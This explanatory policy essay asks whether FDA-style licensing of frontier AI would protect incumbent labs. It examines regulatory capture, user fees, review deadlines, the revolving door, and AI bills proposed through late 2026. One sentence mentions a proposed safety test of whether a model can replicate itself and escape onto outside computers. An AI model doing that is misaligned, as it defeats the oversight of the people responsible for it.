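# FDA regulatory capture and the argument that AI licensing would protect incumbent labs

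## The 2023 licensing proposals and the objection drawn from the FDA

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence leads its regulator to serve the industry instead of the public. Critics of AI regulation often say that drug companies have captured the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell. They use this example to argue against AI licensing, which would require developers to get government permission to build or release AI models above some threshold. They argue that an AI agency with powers similar to the FDA's would end up protecting the largest AI labs from competitors.

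The argument took its present form in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency to license powerful AI models. Congress had passed no licensing law by early December 2026, although one bill then before the Senate would create a licence.

### How the FDA approves a drug

A company with a promising molecule tests it on animals and then on people. Phase I of the human trials tests for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and Phases II and III examine safety and efficacy in patients. The company then assembles the results and manufacturing data into a very large dossier called the new drug application. FDA staff review the application, and the company may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. After approval, the FDA can still order further trials, require a new label or take the drug off the market.

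These powers rest mainly on two laws. Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people. The act required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but an application took effect automatically after sixty days unless the agency objected. Congress amended the act in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States. The amendments also required companies to prove through well-controlled trials that a drug worked, and to wait for the agency's approval before selling it.

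Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the agency, calls this system approval regulation. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to experiment with a product before marketing it, then uses the resulting data to decide whether the firm may market all or part of it. The link between compulsory experiments and a veto distinguishes drug regulation from the fees, forms and tests that governments everywhere require before a business may open, and from the food inspections that make up most of the FDA's work.

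Carpenter adds that the main cost of the system is the experiments, not the agency's decision. A drug company would therefore still pay most of the bill even if the reviewer were perfectly fair and prompt. He also describes a long relationship between drug companies and the FDA. Companies earn more from new products than from old ones, partly because of patents, so even a rich company has strong reasons to behave well in front of the agency that will judge its next drug. This gives the FDA leverage over companies, but also gives them a reason to cultivate the agency.

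### Capture and barriers to entry

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of capture in 1971, arguing that industries tend to acquire regulation and use it for their own benefit, often by keeping rivals out. Capture and barriers to entry are separate, though people often conflate them because of this history, and much of the dispute over AI licensing depends on the difference.

Suppose an agency with no ties to industry requires a $100 million trial because nothing cheaper would reveal a dangerous side effect. A company with ten drugs on the market can pay for the trial out of revenue, but a start-up has to raise the money from investors, and some start-ups won't be able to. The established firm, or incumbent, then has a regulatory moat, which is protection from competitors that comes from the cost or difficulty of complying with rules, even though nobody has captured the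 agency. Conversely, a captured regulator might approve weak drugs from large and small companies alike, which would harm patients and do little for incumbents.

Evidence that approval is costly does not show whom the regulator serves, and evidence that officials lean towards applicants does not show that large applicants gain more than small ones. The two problems also have different remedies. Rules on conflicts of interest could make an agency more independent without making trials cheaper, while a fee waiver would make it cheaper for small firms to apply but would not make the agency more independent.

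### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of the AI industry. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, reproduces his three-part proposal. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. The government would write safety standards, including specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it can replicate itself and escape onto outside computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit compliance.

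This is approval regulation in Carpenter's sense, because the tests are compulsory and the licence depends on them. When a senator suggested the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, as a model, Altman agreed that the "NRC is a great analogy", according to *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, which the libertarian magazine Reason published the same day. Marcus, in testimony that Carpenter quotes, called instead for "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI" to weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment. The lawyer Andrew Tutt had already proposed an "FDA for Algorithms" in 2017.

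IBM's Montgomery instead wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk, and to leave the underlying technology alone. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her on a new agency, she answered that the government should build on what it already had. Reason reports that she also pointed out that existing law covers many harms. An employer or a lender is liable for discrimination whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision. The three witnesses therefore did not all agree on licensing, and only one of the two companies present asked for it.

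At the hearing itself, Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, feared that a few big companies would end up controlling AI. Altman replied that very few companies could afford to train models like GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, and that this might even help, because the agency would have only a few companies to watch. Marcus warned that a handful of companies able to afford complying with complex rules could capture the regulator and escape competition from start-ups. He was among the first to raise this objection to an FDA for AI, but he had asked for such an agency himself and evidently did not think the objection settled the matter.

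### The first replies

In the Reason article, Ronald Bailey attacked the FDA mainly for slowness. He wrote that a new drug takes 12 to 15 years to get from the laboratory to the bedside, and that delayed approvals cause more deaths than quick approvals of drugs that the agency later withdraws. He thought that the NRC had nearly destroyed nuclear power through regulation. He mentioned capture only when reporting Marcus's warning.

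That week, *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, from the free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, called licensing "Sam Altman's regulatory moat". The group based its case on compliance costs, arguing that they discourage entrepreneurs from entering the market and that Altman could easily favour such costs because OpenAI was already an incumbent with billions in support. It added that if duties begin at a certain size, a promising start-up has a reason to stay below that size. The group also feared political abuse, since a government that grants licences can withhold them from companies whose products it dislikes.

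Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two policy analysts who favour light regulation, argued against an "FDA for algorithms" in a 2023 essay. In the passage that AI Now reproduces, they said licensing and related proposals would lead to "technological stagnation" and that the United States would lose its lead in computing.

None of these replies quite makes the capture argument that people now associate with the FDA. Bailey, like Thierer and Chilson, complained that approval regulation is too strict, whereas critics who allege capture usually complain that a regulator is too accommodating. The two complaints are compatible only if strictness hurts newcomers more than incumbents. Americans for Prosperity did claim this, but on the grounds of cost, and its argument would hold even if no one at the agency favored incumbents.

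### The objection in four steps

Put together from these pieces, the full objection runs as follows.

1. Drug companies have captured the FDA.
2. The capture favours established drug companies over newcomers.
3. An AI licensing agency would share the features that led to capture at the FDA.
4. AI licences would therefore entrench the leading AI labs.

The opening claim is factual and usually rests on three channels of influence. Drug companies pay user fees, which fund the agency's reviews of their products under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA). Staff move between the agency and the industry through what critics call the revolving door. Companies also help shape the standards of evidence their drugs must meet. The AI Now Institute, which takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency, regards both the fees and the revolving door as real problems. It objects in particular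 that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay it.

Critics often skip the second step, from capture to entrenchment. A small biotechnology company also wants a quick and friendly review, perhaps more urgently than a large one, because it may have only one product and limited cash. If fees and job prospects make FDA reviewers more lenient toward every applicant, newcomers may benefit at the public's expense. To show that capture entrenches incumbents, a critic has to show that the biggest companies have most of the influence, or that the resulting rules burden small companies more.

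The strength of the third step depends on the design of the AI agency and on how AI models differ from drugs. Carpenter doubts that the FDA's methods would transfer easily. A drug is a definite molecule developed by a known company, and regulators know roughly which side effects to look for. An AI product is harder to define, and nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst harms. He thinks approval regulation is more feasible in an industry with few producers, and Altman had made a similar point to the senators. But having few producers can also support the objection, because an agency that oversees five companies has few other places to learn about the technology or recruit people who understand it.

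Even if the argument is sound up to this point, the size of the harm remains in question. By Altman's own account, the expense of training kept nearly everyone out of the frontier before any licence existed. The harm from licensing is therefore the protection it would give incumbents beyond what the cost of computing already provides.

People who make the objection also disagree about intent. In one version, the labs seek licences in order to hurt their rivals. Americans for Prosperity hinted at this when it stressed how little it would cost OpenAI to support the idea. In the other version, licensing entrenches the incumbents whatever anyone intends. Marcus's warning, for example, does not depend on bad faith. The labs' executives may sincerely fear their own technology and the officials may be honest, but the burden will still fall hardest on the companies least able to bear it.

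The two versions require different evidence. The claim about motive predicts that the leading labs will keep asking for licences as long as licences would protect them. The claim about structure does not depend on what the labs ask for, and can be tested only by looking at how comparable rules affect comparable markets.

### What became of the proposals

The labs' later conduct fits poorly with the version of the objection about motive. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, contrasts Altman's 2023 Senate appearance with his return on 8 May 2025. In 2023 he had proposed a federal agency to license and audit models. Two years later, in a hearing about competition with China, he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Someone who thinks OpenAI wanted licensing to keep out competitors could answer that it dropped the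 request once a friendlier government offered it no regulation at all, which would suit an incumbent just as well. But that would mean OpenAI did not need licences to protect its position.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a shift from the licensing discussions of 2023 to laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks, documents that explain how they assess and reduce severe risks. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws. All three states require disclosure, and Illinois also requires outside evaluation, but none requires developers to get a permit.

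The federal government became more interested after April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that lets companies voluntarily share new models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

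The government soon went further than the order by intervening in individual releases. Within weeks it had forced Anthropic to pull the latest version of Mythos and had paused the launch of an OpenAI model, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, nevertheless said in July that "There will not be an FDA for AI." He objected to a central agency that would require "a team of lawyers" before a company could release a model.

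Two companies published their own plans that June. OpenAI's blueprint would require developers to have frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, tested before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is the Commerce Department's model-testing body. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading for the Institute for Security and Technology, shows that this would do little to restrain a developer, because CAISI could not block a release and the company could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, took aviation regulation as its model and would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

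Anthropic then retreated. In October a draft bill that it had been circulating to lawmakers leaked. Under its terms, described in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to stop a model, and the court would decide without deferring to the department. After criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the bill's language on overriding state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Hashim attributes the draft to Anthropic's desire for protection from a capricious government that had singled it out, which would mean that the lab feared the regulator more than it hoped to use it.

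The White House relied on promises from AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord in September, and in early December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, were reporting informally to the White House, which raised doubts about the agency's independence. Political pressure of this kind is not capture by industry, though a company with friends in the White House might benefit from it.

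*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress at the start of December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. It relies on independent organisations to verify developers' safety work and sets no binding federal safety standards.
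- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on 3 December, also relies on independent verifiers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet government standards. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

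The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains a licensing system, but it licenses verification organisations, not developers. These organisations must show that they are independent of the AI industry. The table sorts the main proposals by what each would impose on developers.

| Proposal | Testing before release | Power to stop a release | Licence for developers? |
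|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's Senate proposal, May 2023 | Required | Agency refuses or revokes a licence | Yes |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary | None | No |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Required | None | No |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Required | Government can block or reverse | No, but a veto |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Required, by outside evaluators | Court order only | No |
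| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Outside verification | Government can block | No, but a veto |
| MONITOR Act | Outside verification | No release without approval | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Required, by government evaluators | Commerce Secretary can block | No, but a veto |

The SAFE AI draft, which provides for a veto without a licence, resembles the 1938 drug law, which let a product go on sale unless the agency objected. The MONITOR Act is closer to the 1962 law. The SAFE AI draft still counts as approval regulation by Carpenter's definition because it combines compulsory tests with a veto, so an objection based on the FDA applies to it about as well as to a true licence.

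Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act set its thresholds with the risk of protecting incumbents in mind. In the July text, a "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. It must publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. Only a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must be assessed by a licensed verifier. The heaviest duties would therefore fall on the incumbents, and officials could raise the thresholds as training costs change. Khan, writing about OpenAI's similar promise to spare start-ups, thinks such duties would still work as a "tollbooth" when a smaller company tries to enter the frontier tier. How much they would protect incumbents depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for compliance.

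## Fees paid by drug companies and their effect on FDA decisions

Drug companies pay for most of the FDA's work on new medicines. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, their user fees covered 77% of the agency's spending on drug review, or $1.36 billion out of $1.76 billion, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The share was 7% in 1993, the first year of fees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024).

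Critics infer that an agency so dependent on an industry's fees will regulate it leniently. Researchers have mostly tested this indirectly, by studying the review deadlines that the FDA accepted in exchange for the fees.

### What companies pay and what they get

Before PDUFA passed in 1992, Congress paid for drug reviews out of general revenue, and the FDA had too few reviewers to keep up. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004) found in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that drugs approved from 1979 to 1986 took almost 34 months on average to get through the FDA, and those approved from 1987 to 1992 took 28. The delay kept useful drugs from patients and cost companies sales while their patents ran down. Under the new law, companies agreed to pay for more reviewers, and the FDA agreed to work faster.

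A company pays the first fee when it submits an application. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the fee is $4,600,753 for an application that needs clinical data and half that for one that does not, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page. In 1993 the full fee was $100,000. After approval, the company owes an annual fee, now $416,857, for each product on the market, up to five products per application. The law sets the rates so that annual fees supply 80% of the revenue and application fees the other 20%. The FDA can waive the application fee for a small company's first drug.

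In return, the FDA aims to finish 90% of standard reviews within ten months and 90% of priority reviews, which are mainly for drugs that may meet an unmet medical need, within six. No law requires the agency to meet these dates, as KFF Health News noted in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008). The FDA can also meet a deadline without approving the drug, because it only has to "review and act on" the application, and a letter listing the drug's deficiencies counts as acting. The first PDUFA allowed twelve months for a standard review, and the agency met that goal. But according to Berndt and colleagues, only 14% of the standard drugs that eventually won approval in those years were approved within twelve months. The rest took longer, often because the FDA had asked the company to do more work.

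The FDA's authority to collect the fees expires every five years, and the current term ends in September 2027. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry, and Congress has generally accepted the result unchanged. Legislators believe they must pass the renewal because the agency could not do without the money. In August 2026, the FDA released the proposed terms for 2028 to 2032, as the law firm Akin Gump reported in *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). The health secretary must send the final agreement to Congress by 15 January 2027.

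### How dependence on fees could affect decisions

A company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and if the agency rejects the drug, the company can resubmit it without paying again. The FDA pools the fees instead of spending each one on the review of the drug it came from. BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, writes in *PDUFA At-a-Glance* (2026) that fees "do not influence or guarantee approval of any specific drug". The size of the fee supports this for a single application, since one full fee is about 0.3% of what the FDA collects in a year.

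One approval more or less would hardly affect the FDA's budget, even though only approved products owe the annual fee. The law fixes the total that the agency should collect, using a formula based mainly on inflation and workload, and the agency then works out the rate. Another approved product mostly makes the fee a little lower for everyone else. Companies paid for 2,781 products in 2025, so each one accounts for a tiny share of the total.

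The FDA's dependence on fees is more likely to matter when PDUFA is up for renewal. If the industry opposed renewal, the FDA could lose the money that pays most of its drug reviewers. FDA managers therefore have a reason to meet the review times they promised, even when a reviewer wants another month with the data.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) explains why deadlines could lower the quality of decisions. A missed deadline is immediately visible, and a budget cut is a quick and certain punishment, whereas the damage from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. An official who wants to protect the agency's funding may therefore focus too much on meeting deadlines, even without wishing to favour any company.

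Established companies supply most of the fee money because they pay annual fees on products already on sale, and this may give them more influence in talks to renew the fee program. But the resulting pressure on the FDA to review drugs quickly also helps small applicants.

### Faster approvals

PDUFA made approvals faster. Berndt and colleagues analysed 662 drugs, some approved before the law and some after, adjusting for the type of disease, priority status and a decline in approval times that had begun years earlier. Typical approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. If the earlier trend had continued, they would have fallen to about 20.4 months, so the law accounts for roughly six of the ten months saved. Most of the gain came in the first five years.

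The estimate depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued. It also combines the effects of hiring more reviewers and setting deadlines, which have different implications for safety. A larger staff can finish sooner without doing less work on each drug, but a deadline without new hires may force reviewers to stop early.

### Approvals just before the deadline

In March 2008, Carpenter and two colleagues, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that tested whether drugs approved just before an FDA review deadline had more safety problems later, as would be expected if deadlines cut reviews short. Of the drugs approved near a deadline, 14% were later withdrawn by their makers for safety reasons or had to carry a "black box" warning, the FDA's most severe, compared with 3% of the others.

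The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. One of its officials, Douglas Throckmorton, also said that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, the drugs in the comparison group are exceptions and may be unusual in other ways.

That July, Carpenter conceded that his team had missed "four or five" black box warnings, but he said the FDA's own records had errors too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later had a serious safety problem, compared with 5% of 226 others. The difference had shrunk from nearly fivefold to threefold. These percentages are only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few missing warnings could change the result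 that much.

The 2012 paper by Carpenter and colleagues covered a longer period and more kinds of safety problem. It again found that approvals clustered just before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may be because officials and the company settle the label warnings and the plan for managing risks late in a review, and this work may suffer when time is short. Carpenter and colleagues added that deadlines could still do more good than harm.

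In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the data after removing what they considered errors and adding variables that the 2012 paper had left out. They found that the link between deadlines and safety was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also argued the agency's side in 2008, so he was not neutral, but the criticism is reasonable. A drug with a questionable safety record takes longer to review, so it is more likely to be still under review when the deadline arrives. It may also cause more harm later, however much time the reviewer has. The published evidence therefore leaves a real possibility that deadlines reduce safety, but it doesn't settle whether the effect exists or how large it is.

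Proof that review deadlines affect FDA decisions would not show that the companies paying the fees had captured the agency. Congress could have set the same deadlines while funding the reviews itself, and reviewers might have rushed just as much. Evidence of capture would be, for example, that the FDA became more lenient as it grew more dependent on fees, or that it treated the largest payers better. The deadline studies test neither of these. They are relevant to industry influence only because companies help negotiate the deadlines and may have obtained ones that serve companies better than patients.

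### Drugs approved before and after the fees

In a 2014 *Health Affairs* paper, Cassie Frank and colleagues compared drugs approved before and after PDUFA was enacted in 1992. Over up to sixteen years of follow-up, 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after PDUFA received a new black box warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 21.2 of every 100 approved before it. Lower standards could explain the increase, but much else changed between the two periods. The FDA may have become quicker to issue warnings, or companies may have developed riskier drugs.

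*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) looked only at withdrawals and found no significant change. About 2 to 3% of drugs left the market in each period, at about the same speed. Both findings can be true, because withdrawals are so rare that a modest increase would be hard to detect, and a drug can receive a severe warning and stay on sale.

Philipson and colleagues also tried to weigh the benefit of faster approval against the harm. They used sales figures for 284 drugs to estimate that earlier access was worth $18 billion to $31 billion to companies and patients together. They divided this sum by the value of a year of life to get 180,000 to 310,000 life-years saved. For the harm, they blamed PDUFA for every withdrawal of a new drug approved under it and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. This gave a loss of about 56,000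 life-years, which they called an extreme upper bound.

The gap between the estimated benefit and harm is smaller than the published figures suggest. The estimate of life-years saved is based on what people paid for the drugs, not on measured improvements in their health. The published range assumes that a life-year is worth $100,000. Philipson and colleagues cite values of up to $300,000, at which the same dollar benefit equals only 60,000 to 103,000 life-years. The upper bound on harm covers only drugs that left the market. It omits injuries from drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings, and the cost of drugs that did not work.

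The calculation still gives some support to Ronald Bailey's argument that delay leads to deaths, since a faster agency may serve the public even if it makes more mistakes. But the data end in 2002, when fees covered 47% of the cost of drug review, so they don't cover the later period when the share rose above three-quarters.

### Fees and political control

Defenders of fees also argue that if Congress paid for everything, the FDA would depend on politicians, who can withhold money from an agency that displeases them. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gets its money from outside the annual budget, which is a common explanation for its independence.

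Danny Finley, a Harvard law student, argued in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds* in January 2026 that fees expose the FDA to capture without protecting it from politics. He cited two disputed approvals as evidence of capture. The FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, against the advice of its expert committee. It also approved Elevidys, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, after a senior official overruled reviewers who thought the data inadequate. Two teenagers who took Elevidys later died of liver failure, and the agency restricted its use.

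Those cases raise fair questions about the FDA's judgment, but they don't show that fees were the cause. Every applicant without a waiver or exemption pays, including those the agency turns down. Finley's evidence on politics is stronger. The Trump administration laid off nearly 3,500 FDA employees in July 2025 even though industry was paying much of the agency's budget. The FDA also stops collecting fees during a government shutdown.

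PDUFA also makes the fees depend on Congress. Each year Congress has to specify in a spending law how much the FDA may collect. The agency may spend the fees only if its ordinary funding stays above a minimum, and in 2025 it had to put at least $288 million of public money into drug review. If Congress cut that contribution far enough, the FDA would also lose access to more than $1 billion in fees. Legislators wrote this rule to stop fees from replacing public money, but it leaves the agency vulnerable to a hostile Congress. The FDA has some protection because it can carry unspent fees forward, and it had about eleven and a half weeks' worth in reserve at the end of fiscal year 2025.

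### Who would pay for an AI regulator

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase CAISI's funding. A regulator that had to approve frontier models would need far more money than CAISI has now, and the labs are an obvious source of funding.

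The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed funding AI regulation through mandatory industry fees in *Safe before sale* (2023), its study of how FDA methods might apply to AI. It also recommended a budget on the scale of regulators in fields such as medicine. The institute saw mandatory fees as a way to keep a regulator independent, which is nearly the opposite of how critics of the FDA see them.

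A drug company with 100 products on the market would supply only about 3% of the FDA's fee revenue. If the six companies in the White House accord shared the cost of an AI agency with a budget like the British agency's, each would supply about a sixth of its money. The six would also agree more easily on what to ask for than the many drug companies do, whose interests often conflict. An AI regulator that negotiated its budget with these companies every few years would therefore be in a weaker position than the FDA.

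Congress could avoid much of this by copying the fees without the renewal talks. Many of the FDA's smaller fee programmes are permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service, so fees need not expire every five years. A law could charge every developer above a certain size, set the total by formula and make the fee the same whether or not a model passes. Congress could also fund the regulator itself. The British body costs about $80 million a year, a small sum for the federal government, although a budget as large as FDA drug review's would be harder to find.

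Some current plans, such as the July text of the FRONTIER Act and the White House accord, would instead have labs pay private auditors. A lab may then be able to replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one. FDA fees do not create this risk, because a drug company that dislikes the FDA's reviewers has no other American agency to apply to. The FRONTIER Act's rules on the independence of licensed verifiers address part of the problem. It would also help if the government assigned the auditor and charged the lab for the audit.

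Deadlines could also put more pressure on an AI regulator than they do on the FDA. A drug stays off the market when the FDA runs late, but under OpenAI's June blueprint a company could release its model even if testing wasn't finished. An overworked tester would have to hurry or let the model through unexamined, and the company would have little reason to want the tester to have more staff.

So far, the pressure on CAISI has come from the White House. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to the president's science and cyber advisers, whom the commerce secretary had invited months earlier to help run CAISI. News that CAISI staff were informally reporting to the White House came out in November. By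 then, according to ABC News, the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its test results, and members of Congress had asked why.

Some critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. CAISI was publicly funded when it came under White House control, and the FDA layoffs suggest that industry fees would not have prevented this. Protection from the White House would have to come from rules on who can appoint, direct and dismiss the regulator's staff. Seven former FDA commissioners have called for the agency to become independent in this way, though Finley doubts that the Supreme Court would allow it.

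## Staff who move to industry, and industry's part in setting standards

FDA staff may have personal reasons to please drug companies, whoever funds the agency. *The FDA Revolving Door* (Yang, 2023) cites an estimate by Janet Woodcock, a former head of the agency's drug centre, that companies can pay FDA staff twice what the agency pays. Critics worry that reviewers are lenient with companies that might hire them, and that officials who have left use their contacts to help their new employers.

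The prospect of a job in industry could also make a reviewer stricter. If companies hire former regulators for their expertise, the best way to impress a future employer is to review thoroughly. Yang summarises studies of other agencies, whose findings are mixed. Patent examiners and insurance commissioners were lenient towards possible employers. But law firms were more likely to hire the more aggressive lawyers from the Securities and Exchange Commission, and banks hired more of their regulators when enforcement was high.

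### How many reviewers leave for industry

In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, two doctors at Oregon Health and Science University, used government personnel records, LinkedIn and company websites to look for 55 people who had reviewed blood and cancer drugs approved by the FDA from 2001 to 2010. About half (27) still worked at the FDA and 26 had left, according to Mezher (2016), in *FDA and the Public Interest*. Of those who left, 15 had gone to work for drug companies or consult for them. Ten were employees and seven were consultants, including two who were both, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Bien and Prasad could not trace another eight, so the true number may be higher.

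Of the 55 reviewers, 27% moved to industry. BioSpace's *FDA Job Cuts, Key Departures Bring ‘Revolving Door’ Debate Front and Center* mistakenly states that more than half did, which is the share among only those who left the FDA.

The study had no comparison group. Cancer specialists who leave a government job have only a few kinds of employer to choose from, and nobody knows whether FDA reviewers join drug companies more often than similar doctors do. Bien and Prasad also did not test whether the 15 had made different decisions from their colleagues. They could not include the reviewers of rejected drugs, because the FDA kept the documents on those drugs secret.

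Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the FDA, told KFF Health News that many people check each decision, so a single reviewer would find it hard to do something improper unnoticed. He also thought companies hire former staff because they are nervous about the FDA and need someone who understands it.

### Do future jobs affect decisions?

For her doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University, Yang used LinkedIn to trace the careers of 724 FDA reviewers who had worked on 1,121 drug applications between 2009 and 2019. Of these reviewers, 142 later joined a drug company that had applied to the FDA in that period.

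The reviewers who later moved to industry were no more likely than their colleagues to approve a drug on the first attempt. But the drugs they had reviewed went on to receive more reports of side effects than other drugs from the same companies, which Yang takes as a sign of less rigorous review. She found this pattern among supervisors. Junior reviewers who later moved to industry instead took longer to review drugs, as one would expect if they were trying to show off their expertise.

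Only 32 of the 7,352 pairings of reviewer and application in the data involved a company that later hired the reviewer, so Yang looked at whether reviewers favoured companies in places where they might want to live. Reviewers who later moved to industry were more lenient, and took longer, when the applicant was close to their first industry employer or their old college. The college result is more persuasive because reviewers had chosen their colleges long before they saw the application.

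This is still thin evidence of leniency. Yang started with 1,738 reviewers and could reliably match fewer than half of them to a career history. Her data include only drugs the FDA eventually approved. Counts of side-effect reports also depend on how many people take a drug and how ill they are. Yang adjusted for the number of Medicare patients taking each drug, but the controls she lists do not include the disease it treats. If companies prefer to hire cancer reviewers, and cancer drugs produce more reports, the pattern could arise without any leniency. A typical review team has about six members, which makes it hard to attribute the outcome to any one of them.

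Yang also found benefits from the revolving door. Companies that employed people with more FDA experience later produced drugs with fewer reported side effects, which supports Sharfstein's view that companies hire former FDA staff for their expertise. Their applications were also more likely to succeed at the first attempt, which could reflect either better applications or influence over former colleagues. She does not estimate whether the benefits outweigh the harm.

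### What former officials may do

In July 2024 The BMJ, a medical journal, published emails in which FDA ethics staff advised two officials who were leaving for the vaccine maker Moderna. Both had worked on approvals of covid-19 vaccines. According to BMJ Group's *Practice highlights “critical loophole” in the revolving door*, the ethics staff told them, without being asked, that they could still work "behind the scenes" to influence the agency, although there were limits on lobbying it themselves. Peter Lurie, a former FDA associate commissioner, thought the ethics staff were probably just doing their job, but he objected to the rule, which lets former officials direct a company's campaign on a matter they handled in government. The FDA replied that working behind the scenes is not necessarily lobbying.

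The BMJ found that every FDA commissioner since 2000 had gone on to work for industry. Scott Gottlieb, for example, joined Pfizer's board within about three months of leaving the agency in 2019. People also move from industry to the FDA. BioSpace reports that Robert Califf received $2.7 million from Verily, a health company owned by Google's parent, before he began his second term as commissioner in 2022.

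These cases show that the rules allow a good deal of influence and that companies value people who have run the FDA, but not that the FDA decided anything differently as a result. The European Union has tighter rules. Staff who leave the European Medicines Agency must report any new job they take within two years, and the agency's director can forbid work related to what they did in their last three years there.

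### How the FDA and industry negotiate the rules

Companies can try to change what every reviewer must ask for, rather than rely on a friendly reviewer. They get a regular opportunity when PDUFA comes up for renewal every five years. The FDA and the companies negotiate terms and put them in a "commitment letter" to Congress. Legislators feel they must renew the fees, so they often use the same law to make other changes to drug regulation.

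*The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (Mitchell, Trivedi and Bach, 2022) reviews what all the earlier renewal laws changed besides user fees. It finds that they changed the evidence required for approval, created faster routes to market, and involved industry more in FDA decisions. Most of the changes favoured industry.

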